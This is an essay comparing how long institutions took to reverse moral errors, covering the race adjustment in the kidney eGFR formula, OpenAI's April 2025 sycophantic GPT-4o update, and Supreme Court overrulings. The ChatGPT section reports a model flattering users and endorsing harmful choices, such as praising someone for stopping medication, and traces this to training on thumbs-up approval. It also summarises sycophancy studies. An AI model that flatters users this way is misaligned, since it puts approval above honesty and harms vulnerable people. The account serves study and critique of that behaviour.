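The 1999 paper explained the multiplier by saying that on average "black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in 1,248 adults with kidney disease. They confirmed that the average difference was real. At the same age, sex and creatinine level, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8% higher than the others. Adjusting for height, body composition and urinary creatinine reduced the difference only to 8.7%. The 1999 explanation was therefore weak, since body build accounts for at most about a third of the difference.

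An average is also a poor guide to individuals. If a Black patient had kidneys as healthy as a white patient's and no more creatinine, the formula still raised the Black patient's result by 16% or 21%. Children's formulas used height instead of race, so a Black teenager's kidney function could appear to improve when he turned 18 and doctors switched to the adult formula.

### A default in the laboratory software

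Guidelines called for laboratories to report the estimate whenever they tested creatinine. The clinical chemist Greg Miller told Titus (2021) that more than 90% of American laboratories did so. Some reports gave two values, one of them for Black patients, so a doctor could at least see the adjustment. Other reports gave one value with a note to multiply it if the patient was Black.

Some hospitals used records software from Epic that could take a patient's race from the registration desk and display only the adjusted result. Melanie Hoenig, a kidney specialist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Titus that some doctors believed they weren't using race when they were. Colleagues were also surprised to learn that the figure was an estimate.

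Researchers published the formula, guideline writers recommended it, laboratory directors installed it and a clerk typed in the patient's race. None of them had to decide that a particular Black patient should wait longer for a kidney. Doctors had little reason to suspect a problem. Even so, some ignored the adjustment. The University of Washington's transplant team already used the lower value for everyone.

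### Students who asked about it

Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, said in an article for the health news site STAT, carried by UCSF (2020), that people like her had been raising the issue for "well over a decade". The objections, which by her account began before mid-2010, changed little at the time.

In 2015 Hoenig was explaining the formula to first-year students at Harvard when one of them, Cameron Nutt, asked why it made kidney function look better in the group most likely to suffer kidney failure. Black Americans are about three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, according to figures quoted in AAMC's *Confronting race in diagnosis*. The formula could still have been right, because a group can have more kidney disease and also more creatinine at any given level of kidney function. But Nutt's question led Hoenig and her students to read the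 underlying studies, and they found no compelling reason to keep the multiplier. They persuaded the head of the laboratory and a series of committees. Martha Pavlakis, the director of the transplant institute, would not wait for a software update, and Beth Israel began using the lower value for all patients on 1 January 2017.

At the University of Washington, Naomi Nkinsi, one of five Black students in a class of around 100, objected after a similar lecture. The university dropped race from the formula on 1 June 2020, after about two years of discussion. Vanderbilt and Mass General Brigham made the same change that summer. Students probably noticed the problem because their teachers had to explain how the formula worked, while practising doctors saw only its output.

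In June 2020 the New England Journal of Medicine published a review of more than a dozen clinical formulas that used race, including ones for heart failure and for births after a caesarean. One of its three authors, Leo Eisenstein, had questioned the kidney formula with Nutt in 2015. The review appeared weeks after the murder of George Floyd, while Black Americans were suffering badly in the pandemic, and attracted far more notice than earlier criticism. The chairman of a powerful congressional committee asked medical associations to correct the misuse of race in their formulas. Grubbs thought the reaction showed "who is listened to, and who is taken seriously".

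Hospitals that acted alone chose different replacements, so the same patient could have a different kidney score in each city. Washington deleted the race multiplier, while Beth Israel reported both values as a range. UCSF had switched in 2019 from adjusting for race to adjusting for muscle mass. Some of its doctors petitioned against that too, because the racial adjustment had been justified by a theory about muscle mass. Changing a label may not change the practice, just as the FHA's practices continued after it took race out of its mortgage manual.

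### The task force and the new formula

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force. Its members compared more than 20 formulas on criteria such as accuracy, test availability and likely effects on care. In March 2021, before the task force had finished, the presidents of both organizations said that formulas should not use race. In September the task force recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt a new formula. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues had produced it by refitting the 2009 data without race, as they reported in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021).

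They tested it on 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black, whose GFR researchers had measured directly.

| Formula | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new formula is not more accurate than the old one. It raised the gap between the two groups' errors from 3.2 points to 7.6, the same increase that occurred when hospitals deleted the multiplier. Deletion left nearly all of the error with Black patients, while the new formula spreads it over both groups. The split depends on the share of Black participants in the data. When Inker and colleagues varied that share, the error moved from one group to the other but the gap stayed the same.

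Statistics alone therefore could not settle which formula to use, because the choice depended on a moral judgement about which errors were worse. The old formula tended to make Black patients look healthier than they were, which delayed their care. The new one tends to make them look sicker than they are and everyone else healthier. Since Black patients had more kidney failure and got fewer transplants, it seems right to prefer errors that bring their treatment forward.

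The evidence that the old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function is also weaker than most accounts suggest. When Inker and colleagues corrected for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the overestimate for Black participants disappeared, although the gap between groups remained. Only 14 of the Black participants in the test had a measured GFR below 30, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy near the transplant threshold.

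For all three formulas, between 85% and 90% of estimates fell within 30% of the measured value. By that standard, any estimate from 14 to 26 would be acceptable for a patient whose true GFR is 20. Miller, who sat on the task force, doubted that such an uncertain number should determine when a patient qualifies for a transplant list. With a sharp cut-off at 20, even a small error can change a patient's eligibility, whether or not race causes it.

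Inker had helped write the 2009 formula and also sat on the task force, whose recommendation rested mainly on her team's study. Andrew Levey, who led the work on the 1999 formula, was a co-author of that study. So people who had built the adjustment were prominent in replacing it, much as the CDC reviewed its own Tuskegee study in 1969. But the task force also heard from outside experts, and Inker and colleagues published the figures least favorable to their own formula.

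### The case for keeping the adjustment

Levey, Inker and other kidney specialists had warned in 2020 that deleting the multiplier would make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. Doctors stop some drugs when kidney function is low. A Black patient with diabetes might have to switch from metformin tablets to insulin, which costs more and can have side effects. Doctors might also diagnose kidney disease in people who did not have it. Other patients face the opposite risk with the 2021 formula, because their doctors may miss kidney disease or prescribe drugs that their kidneys cannot handle.

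This is a serious objection, and some of those who raised it wanted to remove race. Chi-yuan Hsu, who led the 2021 study, is quoted in Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?* as saying, "I personally wanted race out of the equation". His team's results still supported the objection. A creatinine formula without race underestimated Black participants' GFR by a median of 4.0 points, compared with 1.1 when race was included. Without race, 31% of the estimates came within 10% of the true value, compared with 42% with it.

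The risk to prescribing was limited at first because many pharmacists still calculated doses with the Cockcroft–Gault formula of 1976, which has no race term and was unaffected by the change in the laboratory's formula. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations urged pharmacists to switch to the race-free estimates. The switch would end the use of conflicting formulas for the same patient, but the 2021 formula's errors would then affect more prescriptions.

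A better answer to the objection is to test the blood for cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter out. Its level hardly differs between Black and other patients with the same GFR. In Hsu and colleagues' study, a formula based on cystatin C, age and sex had a median error of only 0.3 points in both groups. For Black participants, it was about as accurate as the creatinine formula with race. Inker and colleagues got their best results by combining creatinine and cystatin C. More than 90% of the combined estimates were within 30% of the measured value in both groups.

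Laboratories that use cystatin C can drop race without making the estimates worse. This also counts against the defence that nothing better was available. CKD-EPI had published a cystatin C formula in 2012 that omitted race and was about as accurate as the standard one. Guidelines already recommended the test for checking doubtful results, but few doctors ordered it. Early assays varied between laboratories, though Inker said that problem had eased greatly since 2018. Miller's own laboratory ran few of the tests, and he told Titus, "I can't tell you why." For several years, then, hospitals kept a racial adjustment partly because they did not routinely order a second test.

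By contrast, the European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 formula but without a separate value for Black people, because they make up a smaller share of Europe's population, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*. In Inker and colleagues' American data, that version had the largest error for Black participants. The federation also recommends wider use of cystatin C, which would help if laboratories followed the advice.

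### How a national standard sped up the change

In the summer of 2020 Grubbs said she "would be surprised if medicine across the board made substantive changes". About fourteen months later the task force recommended such changes. The Veterans Affairs health system told all its laboratories to switch by 1 April 2022, and AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* reports that most said they had done so. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates starting 27 July 2022.

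The formal reversal came 22 years after the 1999 formula and six years after Nutt's question. Students and their teachers had tried for five years to persuade hospitals separately, and only a handful had changed. Once a national standard existed, each laboratory could correct every later report by replacing the formula in its software, even if the doctors reading the reports had never heard of the dispute. The adjustment had also spread through laboratory software, which had hidden it but made it quick to remove.

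Edwin Lindo, who teaches at the University of Washington, was wary of leaving such reforms to national bodies and argued that change comes from people closest to those affected. The history supports him on how the change began, since the two organizations set up a task force only after students and hospitals had forced them to act. But local action alone would probably have left hospitals using different formulas for many years.

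However, the task force could only recommend the 2021 formula. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. A hospital may have updated its own system while an outside laboratory it uses has not. OPTN had more power than the task force because every transplant programme has to follow its rules.

### Giving back waiting time

Part of the harm was lost waiting time, which OPTN could restore. From 5 January 2023 it gave transplant programmes a year to search the records of Black candidates on their lists. A candidate qualified if an old test result was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or less without it. The programme then applied to move the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that test. Good Morning America covered one woman whose start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

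UNOS, which ran the network, reported that 506 candidates with restored waiting time had received a kidney by July 2023. By June 2025, more than 21,000 Black candidates had received waiting-time credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so many people moved a long way up the list.

The best evidence on results comes from a March 2026 study by Khazanchi, Pavlakis and colleagues, which compared transplant rates before and after the policy using data from January 2022 to June 2025. Boston Medical Center reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, or about one more for every 190 listings. Other changes in the same period could have contributed. But HCPLive (2026) reports that the researchers found no significant change in transplants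 from living donors, as one would expect if the restored waiting time caused the increase. Living donors usually give a kidney to someone they know, regardless of the list. The effect is modest because the policy changed people's places in the queue without adding any kidneys.

Obayemi and colleagues show who missed out at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. The network had identified 274 Black candidates there for possible credit.

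| What happened | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result on file | 104 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 298 years between them, and 27 had received a kidney by July 2024. Nearly as many patients gained nothing because the hospital could not find the right old test. Some had probably had blood tests at clinics whose records Northwestern could not see, and others may have learned of their disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. The scheme therefore worked least well for people whose earlier care had been patchy. It could not help those whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant, or who had died before 2023. Obayemi and colleagues suggest helping patients track down old results. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) proposed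 changes to the duties that programmes still have towards newly registered patients.

Restored waiting time does not compensate anyone for years on dialysis, and the courts have not yet decided whether the network owes more. A Black veteran has sued UNOS under the federal law against racial discrimination in publicly funded programmes, alleging that it inflated his kidney scores and delayed his transplant. A federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss the case on 11 February 2026, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*.

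## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse almost anything they told it. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two public accounts of the episode.

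Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with users or praises them when it should correct them. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* collects examples that users posted. One user who had stopped taking medication was told, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Another claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley into several animals to save a toaster, and ChatGPT praised the choice. OpenAI would not comment on the medication case, but it admitted in its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

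The norm of pleasing the user ahead of being honest came from the way OpenAI scored the model's answers in training. Nobody at OpenAI had told the model to behave this way, and the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy.

### What the thumbs-up button rewarded

The score, which determines the kinds of answer that training makes more likely, combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people may also press thumbs-up because an answer pleases them.

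A new signal can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if accuracy counts for 80% of the total, but loses by 7.5 to 6.5 if the two count equally. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial separately had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

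A liking for flattery does not fully explain why people prefer agreeable AI answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. In the dataset with the strongest tilt, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; the rest were ties. In the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

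But the datasets differed when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's buttons, so OpenAI's explanation remains plausible. The comparison also suggests that a company can get feedback that favors flattery less by changing whom it asks and how.

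### Why the checks missed it

The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that this version, known internally as HH, beat the other candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

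The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to win. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both the training and the trial.

In the remaining, informal check, experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. OpenAI says that some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had a warning and released the model because users liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

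OpenAI could have anticipated the problem, because a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### What the rollback restored

Users complained as soon as the update reached them, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

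On 2 May OpenAI promised to change how it releases models. It would treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials went well. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address the failure well because they let testers' doubts outweigh good results in user trials, but OpenAI still decides whether those doubts are serious enough.

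The version OpenAI restored was itself flattering. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had already received puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

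So the milder flattery continued until August, when OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default. The Times found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, these cases cannot show how often flattery caused a crisis, but they are the most serious harm anyone has linked to it. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

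### Flattery in later models

OpenAI's correction did not end sycophancy in the industry. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether models would support opposite choices for different users. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. In one message the user was leaning one way, and in the other the opposite way. They sent the messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy on this measure has shown no significant trend since 2024.

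*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all chosen because the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. That rate is high, even though any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would look lenient on posts selected this way.

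Developers can reduce sycophancy without retraining a model. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with different system prompts. The paper measured how often the model agreed with users' stated opinions, and how accurate its answers were after a simulated user repeatedly pushed it toward a different answer.

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure |
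|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy ahead of agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement and validation first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Personalization may make sycophancy worse. In its first account, OpenAI offered more personalization as part of the remedy, so that users could choose how ChatGPT behaved. Users who choose a blunter style may well benefit, but when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes worsened sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

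### What flattery does to the people who receive it

In the most realistic of their three experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got a critical one. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

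Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring result. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in ten of the 30 tasks, some after a short chat with an ordinary AI model and some with no chat. The chats narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Flattery would have widened the gap if it had pushed people further the way they already leaned, and 82% of the 249 experts surveyed predicted that the gap would widen. The chatbot favoured the user's side, but it still passed on facts and objections that the user had missed. When the researchers told it to be more supportive, the narrowing disappeared.

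The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with none. A flattering adviser may be better than no adviser and worse than an honest one. The topics also differed, and people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment problem. Neither experiment provides much evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several months, as some people in the Times's cases did.

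Users' preferences help explain why flattery has stayed at the same level. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss political topics and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version of the model less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, although the finished emails were about equally good with either version. But they did not rate the more flattering versions above the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra flattery slightly less useful. A company that follows user ratings therefore has a reason not to make its models more honest and little reason to make them more flattering.

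### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, for instance in their work. Others mainly objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how some committed users felt but not how common those feelings were. Some users who didn't speak English grieved too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning".

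The dispute continued after the model returned. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts about GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand because the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely* (2026) notes. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement,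 and four days later it also stopped offering outside developers the version of GPT-4o that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, though Wu notes that they could still use an older one from November 2024.

The protesters were mostly defending warmth, creativity and a working partner they had learned to rely on, rather than flattery. In principle, a company could keep the warmth and drop the unwarranted agreement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately and found that a friendly tone did not significantly change how much people thought they were in the right. But the two may be hard to separate in practice, because other researchers cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

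### How far the case resembles the older ones

The mistake in the April update was unusually easy to correct. The flattery was so extreme that users could see it in a single reply and post the evidence. Almost nobody defended it, and it already violated OpenAI's Model Spec, so the company could admit the error without giving up any principle. The Church could not admit error over usury so easily. OpenAI also controlled every copy of the model in ChatGPT and could replace them all in a day, whereas American reformers had to change the law on marital rape state by state.

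The flattering update got through review much as the Tuskegee study did in 1969. One reviewer of that study insisted that the men needed treatment, but the others continued it because they thought they could still learn from it. OpenAI's testers also had doubts, and the company set them aside because its figures looked good. In both cases, the decision-makers had not measured what was wrong. Some people harmed by flattery also have no chance to object. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologize to a sister, the sister never sees the conversation.

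The milder flattery that remained better shows what would happen to a less obvious error. Many users do not notice it, and some mistake it for objectivity. Companies have known about it since at least April 2025 and can reduce it, but it has not declined by Conlon and Schwardmann's measure.

A norm that most users shared would be even harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot in 1961 had advised American doctors to hide cancer diagnoses from their patients. Most doctors would have given the advice a thumbs-up, and expert testers from the profession would have noticed nothing odd. The company could have replaced the model within a day, but it would have had little reason to, because few people would have complained.

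## How long the reversals took, and what the cases share

The eight errors lasted between five days and 1,474 years, counting from adoption to formal reversal. The table lists them roughly in order of adoption, and "by" means the actual date may be earlier. The Tuskegee study represents medical consent because nobody can say when doctors began hiding cancer diagnoses.

| Case | Adoption | First recorded objection | Formal reversal | Change in practice | Recognition | What surfaced the error |
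|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church ban on interest | 443 | About 1450 | 1917 | 1822–36 | Never | Bankers' conduct, then priests' questions to Rome |
| Quaker slaveholding | By 1671 | 1688 | 1776 | About 1782 | 1754 | Protests by members |
| Marital rape exemption in England | 1736 | 1888 | 1991 | Unknown | 1991, in part | Campaigners, a survey of wives, a Scottish ruling |
| Tuskegee study | 1932 | By 1965 | 1972 | 1972 | 1997 | An employee and a news agency |
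| Race in FHA mortgage insurance | 1934 | By 1948 | 1962 | Unknown | 2021 | Outside critics, later loan data |
| Newborn surgery without adequate anaesthesia | Unknown | By 1981 | 1987 | By about 2000 | 1996, in part | A mother's complaint and a randomized trial |
| Race in the kidney formula | 1999 | By 2010 | 2021 | From 2021, unevenly | 2021 | Students and their teachers |
| Flattering ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | Before release | 29 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 for the worst of it | By 2 May 2025 | Users' posts |

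The errors also spent their time in different stages.

| Case | Adoption to first objection | First objection to formal reversal | After formal reversal | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church ban on interest | About 1,000 years | About 470 years | No recognition after 109 years | Before the first objection |
| Quaker slaveholding | At least 17 years | 88 years | About 6 years to change in practice | Objection to reversal |
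| Marital rape exemption | 152 years | 103 years | Unknown | Before the first objection |
| Tuskegee study | Up to 33 years | At least 7 years | 25 years to recognition | Before the first objection |
| FHA mortgage insurance | Up to 14 years | At least 14 years | 59 years to recognition | After the reversal |
| Newborn surgery | Unknown | At least 6 years | Up to 13 years to change in practice | After the reversal, among the known stages |
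| Kidney formula | Up to 11 years | At least 11 years | Still uneven after 5 years | Objection to reversal |
| ChatGPT update | None | 5 days | About 3 months of milder flattery | After the reversal |

In the Quaker case, someone objected early and the institution then took generations to act. The kidney formula is the only other case in which the gap between objection and formal reversal was clearly the longest stage. If we leave out the time after the formal reversal, that gap was also the longest stage for the mortgage rule and the ChatGPT update, which makes four of the seven cases with a known starting date.

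The evidence for the three cases that still don't fit is weaker than it looks. For usury, the first stage runs from Pope Leo's letter to the protests in Siena. But according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, councils under Charlemagne extended the ban to laypeople around 800, and the decree of the Council of Vienne, which opened in 1311, implies that some bankers were already defending interest. With those two dates, the first stage shrinks to about 500 years and the second grows to about 600, making the second the longer one. For marital rape, English judges first objected in a reported criminal case in 1888, but Defoe had objected in print nine years before Hale's book came out. The Tuskegee men believed they were receiving treatment, so they had no reason to protest.

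A late first objection may therefore mean only that people who disagreed had no safe or effective way to record their objections. Where records are better, objections seem to come early. Protestants had moral qualms about colonial slavery from the beginning, and several rejected it outright, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*. The dates show more clearly that an objection was seldom enough to reverse a norm. Apart from the ChatGPT update, no institution formally reversed its norm within six years of the first known objection, and American doctors kept concealing cancer from patients for more than a century after Worthington Hooker told them it was wrong.

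### What brought the errors to light

ChatGPT's users found the flattery within days because they could read it in a single reply. The Tuskegee men could not have discovered what was happening to them so directly, because officials had lied about the treatment, and it took an employee with access to the reports to expose the study. Kidney patients also did not know about the race adjustment, but nobody had lied to them, and students noticed it when lecturers explained the formula. So people may discover a hidden norm without a whistleblower if someone has to teach it to newcomers.

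The reversals on redlining and newborn surgery both required quantitative evidence, but of different kinds. Loan data let people compare thousands of lending decisions, but lenders could still reply that the applicants differed in ways other than race. It was harder for doctors to make a similar objection to the fentanyl trial, because babies were randomly assigned to receive the drug. Randomized trials provide strong evidence but are rarely available, since researchers cannot, for instance, randomly assign people a race.

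Evidence mattered most where the defence of the norm was factual. Surgeons who feared that opioids would kill babies had to take notice when babies given opioids did better. No experiment could have refuted Hale's theory that a wife consents to sex once and for all when she marries, but Scotland's example seems to have helped. Scotland had rejected the rule, and English judges could see that marriage there had survived. Such examples don't compel change, however, and India still keeps the rule even though England rejected it in 1991.

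### What delayed the reversals

Slave owners would lose property if the Quakers changed their rule, and for decades they used their position in the yearly meeting to prevent it. Self-interest explains less about the kidney formula, which lasted 22 years although no hospital needed the race adjustment to make money. It survived because software applied it and few people examined it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to please its users but still withdrew the April update in five days, because the damage was public and embarrassing. It left the milder flattery in place for longer. Self-interest is probably most useful for explaining what an institution does after the most visible harm has gone.

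Review by an institution's own experts had mixed results. A 1969 committee let the Tuskegee study continue, while the task force on the kidney formula replaced the formula. One of the formula's makers sat on the task force, so the experts' independence does not explain the difference. By the time the task force met, several hospitals had already dropped the formula's adjustment for race, a congressional committee had asked questions, and anyone could check the published figures. The 1969 committee met for one afternoon and faced no such pressure. In England, a committee of criminal lawyers recommended in 1984 that the marital rape exemption be kept, with one more exception.

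In most of these cases, nobody measured the harm until late. The survey that estimated how common rape in marriage was in Britain appeared in 1989, two years before the marital rape exemption ended. More than eighty years after the FHA insured its early loans, economists were still working out where they were.

The marital exemption and the kidney formula had both been copied widely, but copying delayed the end of the exemption much more. American laboratories all had reason to report the same number for the same blood sample, so most were willing to follow a national recommendation. Each legislature that had copied Hale's rule had the authority to keep it and no comparable reason to match its neighbours. The number of institutions that have copied a norm seems to matter less than whether they will follow a common standard.

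### Why the table cannot show that correction is speeding up

The intervals get shorter down the page, from centuries to decades to days, but two biases could produce this trend even if institutions had not improved at all.

First, the table includes only norms that people have since recognized as wrong. It omits norms that are equally wrong but still widely accepted, however long they have lasted. The table therefore probably understates how long moral errors last.

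Second, a recent error can appear among the reversed cases only if it was short. By 2026, an error that began in 1999 can have lasted at most 27 years, while one that began in 1736 can have lasted 290. Suppose that in every period institutions abandon a third of their mistaken norms after 20 years, a third after 60 and a third after 150. In 2026, the reversed errors adopted in 1800 would have lasted 77 years on average. Of those adopted in 1900, only the 20-year and 60-year errors would have ended, giving an average of 40. Of those adopted in 2000, only the 20-year errors would have ended. The average would fall from 77 to 40 to 20 even though the speed of correction never changed. Poor records exaggerate this apparent decline, because a bad rule that a bishop adopted in 1300 and dropped in 1310 has probably left no trace.

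The kidney formula was in use for 22 of a possible 27 years, a larger share than the Quakers took to renounce slaveholding. A fair test would follow a complete set of norms from adoption, including those still in force. Nobody can do this for moral errors, because nobody has a list of the unrecognized ones.

### Overruled decisions of the US Supreme Court

Courts come closer to a complete list of reversals, because they publish their rulings and say when they abandon one. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* counts 29,202 rulings up to the 2024 term, of which 236 overturned at least one earlier decision. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average. About 57% had lasted less than 25 years, and ten had lasted a century or more. Empirical SCOTUS's *The Strength of Precedent is in the Justices’ Actions, Not Words* (2018), which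 uses a somewhat different dataset, gives a median of 18 years before a decision was overturned and a maximum of 137.

Decisions overturned in the last 20 terms had stood for about 38 years, but that doesn't necessarily mean correction is slowing down, because the Court now has older decisions to overrule. It decided its first case in 1791, so when it first overruled itself, in 1810, its oldest precedent was 19 years old. Today's justices can overrule decisions more than two centuries old. Grouping errors by the date they ended can therefore make correction look slower over time, the opposite of the bias from grouping them by the date they began.

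Overruling is also a poor measure of moral correction. More than a quarter of the overturning rulings concerned economic activity. People also disagree bitterly about whether overturning Roe v. Wade in 2022 corrected an error or was one. And the justices may keep a precedent they think is flawed. According to the Congressional Research Service, they consider whether overruling it would injure people who had relied on it. Slave owners and husbands could have used the same argument to defend the laws that gave them power over others.

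In Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law requiring separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, so the first recorded objection within the Court came the same day. The Court rejected the doctrine of "separate but equal" in public schools 58 years later, in Brown v. Board of Education (1954). As in the Quaker case, the long delay came after the first objection, but here there was no delay before it.

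The Court's reversal did little for most Black pupils at first. In 1955 it told school authorities to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which many in the South took as permission to delay. Ten years after Brown, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Desegregation became rapid only after a 1964 law let the government withhold money from segregated schools and the Court stopped accepting local delays in 1968. Plessy lasted 58 years by Pew's method, but Mississippi's schools stayed segregated for more than 70 years after it was decided.

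The Supreme Court has not formally overruled Buck v. Bell (1927) in the 99 years since it decided the case. The decision allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had labelled "feeble-minded", and the state went on to sterilize thousands of others. In 1942 the Court struck down an Oklahoma law on sterilizing repeat offenders, but on narrower grounds that did not overturn Buck. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, and its governor apologized in 2002. A court can overrule a precedent only when someone brings a suitable case, and few arose once the states had given up these laws, so governments can still cite the ruling.

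### Abandoned treatments and official apologies

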